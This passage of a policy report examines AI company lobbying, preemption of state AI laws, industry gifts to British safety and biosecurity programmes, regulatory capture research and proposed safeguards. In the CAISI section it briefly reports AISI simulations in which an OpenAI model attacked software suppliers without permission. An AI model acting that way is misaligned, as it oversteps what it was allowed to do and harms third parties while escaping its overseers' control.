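In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect companies from state rules if they voluntarily shared information with the federal government. Amodei argued against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in The New York Times that June. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AI companies tried and failed to persuade Congress to prohibit state regulation. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, later urged Congress to adopt the White House framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

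Saxena reports that the June draft would override state laws on how AI models are built, up to the point of deployment, but leave states free to regulate how people use them. States could still punish a company that used a dangerous model illegally, but couldn't stop a developer from training it. This is especially relevant to a funder because upstream prevention works almost entirely before deployment.

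One strong federal licence would do more than several state reporting laws, and a state can't easily check training that happens elsewhere. But overriding state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement could weaken prevention. In 2025 the companies that supported preemption were asking for either that or a voluntary replacement.

The companies have lost most of these fights so far. The 99–1 vote came despite the industry's lobbying, and Trahan's rewrite of her bill would leave the stricter state laws in force.

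### Company money in British programmes

OpenAI gave £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support the project. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published no conditions with the announcement.

The government published the names of seven members of the advisory board. One works for Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter, is listed as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University but also sits on OpenAI's board. His OpenAI role is public and may not affect his advice, but a reader who relied on the government's list wouldn't know that a director of the largest named donor was among the advisers.

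OpenAI and Anthropic promised the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, compared with £165 million of public money for the whole biosecurity initiative. Eastern Eye reported that the government had yet to give details of the laboratory's remit. The government has announced no conditions on the credits.

No conditions have been published. There may be none, or they may be in an unpublished contract. Parliament could ask whether the companies can choose projects, see results early, delay publication or withdraw the credits. The laboratory will probably face one condition even if no contract sets any, because the companies' safety filters block many requests about dangerous pathogens. It will need special access, and the companies will decide who gets it.

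The credits are also worth less than £200 million to the taxpayer. The companies set the price, and if running the models costs them half that price, the gift costs them at most £100 million. If the laboratory would have bought only £20 million of model use with its own budget, the gift saves the public £20 million. The remaining credits pay for extra use, which may be valuable but may also make the laboratory dependent on two suppliers.

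Even a gift with no conditions can affect the choice between prevention and technical work, without bad faith from anyone. A minister can present the biosecurity initiative as a £365 million programme that costs the Treasury £165 million. A licensing office looks expensive by comparison because no company will offer to double its budget. The lack of gifts for prevention is weak evidence of what companies want, because a company would look corrupt if it funded a regulator that decides on its own products.

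### Research and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Lobbying alone is not capture, and neither is persuading officials with a correct argument.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, meaning they affect which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academics. The experts worried mainly that company influence would lead to no rules, weak rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. The study collected opinions about how companies influence policy and didn't measure the effect on any decision.

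Lobbying has since grown quickly, as the experts would have expected. But the industry has been less able to set the agenda than they feared, because voters and state legislators got AI rules onto it despite the industry's objections.

Researchers have studied companies' influence on academia for longer. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. It found that more than half of the AI faculty with known funding sources at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies. A later study by Mohamed Abdalla and other colleagues found that industry authors' presence in language technology research grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022.

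Taking money isn't evidence of bias, and the 2021 study didn't test whether funded researchers reached different conclusions. There is better evidence from medicine. A 2017 review by the Cochrane network, which assesses medical studies, found that research paid for by manufacturers was about a third more likely than other research to reach conclusions favourable to their products. Biased conclusions may be less of a problem in AI safety because public tests let other researchers check many results. The greater danger is probably that funding affects which questions researchers study. A researcher who depends on a company for money and access to models has little reason to study whether the government should have stopped that company's latest release.

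### Does industry steer money away from binding rules?

The American budget doesn't support the simplest version of the claim. Its largest proposed increase is for export enforcement, and it came while Nvidia was spending a record amount on lobbying. The British package fits better, since it has no money for licensing and includes gifts from companies alongside the biosecurity money. But flood barriers and model tests also lack organised opponents, so a government under no industry pressure might have produced the same budget.

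The discussions before the package would provide better evidence. If officials proposed a licensing office and dropped it after companies objected, the claim of company influence would be right for that decision. If nobody proposed one, the reason could be habit, cost or the lack of a law to enforce, although the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed would point out that company influence can also keep a proposal from being made.

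Companies' support for rules counts against the claim, but how much depends on what each position costs them:

| Position | Who has taken it | Likely cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A larger CAISI | OpenAI | Almost none: taxpayers pay, and CAISI can't block a release |
| Disclosure and outside audits | Several large developers | Staff, plus perhaps $1.6 million a year in computing |
| Chip export controls | Anthropic | Little, since they mainly hold back Chinese competitors |
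| Electing supporters of stricter oversight | Anthropic | About $40 million, and tighter rules if it works |
| Government approval before release | OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, who opposed it in 2025 | Delayed sales |

The audit figure is based on the assumption of four investigations a year on the scale of the one into OpenAI's July break-in. These would cost Anthropic about 0.005% of this year's revenue, but they would be a noticeable expense for a small competitor covered by the same law. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party audits. Reuters also reported in September 2026 that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules.

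Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the clearest example of someone changing position. In May 2023 he told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind because licensing was a distant idea in 2023, while by 2025 OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and many competitors. Improvements in Chinese models may also have influenced him.

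Anthropic's election spending is harder to dismiss as insincere than a public statement, because it cost money and could lead to rules that bind Anthropic itself. But it could also lead to rules that Anthropic already meets and its competitors don't. The evidence suggests that most large developers accept rules that make them report and test, but resist or avoid rules that would let an official stop them. The industry therefore doesn't oppose public money for technical work, and even welcomes it for testing. A funder who wants upstream prevention should expect a fight over the legal power to stop developers before any fight over the budget.

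### CAISI and the White House

CAISI's independence matters because it is the American body most likely to supply evidence for a binding decision. In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff, who work for the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office.

CAISI's leadership was already unstable. The director appointed in April lost the job within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as well. In August Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models.

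Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions, and the public record doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. Staff departures or secrecy about hacking abilities could also explain the missing reports.

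The lack of published reports does harm whatever its cause. NIST offered such reports as its measure of results. Without them, Congress can't tell whether an extra $16 million achieved anything, and hospitals can't learn which models are dangerous to them. Their absence also weakens the companies' own case. OpenAI has asked for more money for the centre, but the public has little reason to trust the models that passed its tests if the centre publishes nothing.

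The British case is more reassuring. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project became public in February 2026, and that September AISI published simulations in which OpenAI's newest model attacked software suppliers without permission. So AISI has been willing to publish bad news about a donor at least once. This may have been easier because the gift pays for outside grants, not AISI's testers.

### Safeguards

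Disclosure works best when somebody checks it. After the two campaign groups complained about entries in the EU's lobbying register in 2025, the register's staff investigated and companies changed or removed €47.7 million of declared spending. Only €2.45 million of this was spending that companies had left out, and the rest came from entries that were too high. This undermines the campaigners' suspicion that false entries mostly hide spending. The register is still voluntary and carries no fines.

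Commissioners, senior officials and the members of the European Parliament who lead work on a law must also publish their meetings with lobbyists, according to Japan Today's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say*. Congress could improve American filings cheaply by requiring companies to state their position on each bill. Colorado and Iowa already require this of lobbyists.

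For research, the best evidence is on registering a study's main measure before the study begins. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Before registration became compulsory in 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. The fall is large, though other changes in medicine may explain part of it. A company that funds tests of its own models could register the tests and the passing score in advance, which would make it harder to publish only the good results.

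In a pooled fund, a donor's money isn't tied to a particular project. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies the health effects of air pollution, has received its main funding from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and car makers since 1980. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of research that industry groups had attacked for linking fine particles to early deaths, and largely confirmed the link. A funder with industry money can therefore publish results that industry dislikes. But the institute may be an unusually good example, and one success doesn't show how often such bodies fail.

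The Alignment Project is already a pooled fund, so it needs only small changes. Its organisers could list every adviser's company ties, keep advisers out of decisions that affect a donor they work for, and publish the terms of each gift. Pooling doesn't work for the biosecurity credits, because the laboratory can spend them only on the donors' models. The government could instead ask for cash, or make sure the laboratory can switch to other models, including open-weight ones.

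The evidence for limiting moves between government and industry is weaker. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for an American senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. This suggests that clients pay for access as well as expertise, but it doesn't show that banning such moves improves policy.

A strict ban could also leave a testing body without staff, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. A milder alternative is a waiting period during which former officials may not lobby their old agency or work on models they tested. Agencies would probably have to pay them during this period, as Google DeepMind already does for some departing researchers.
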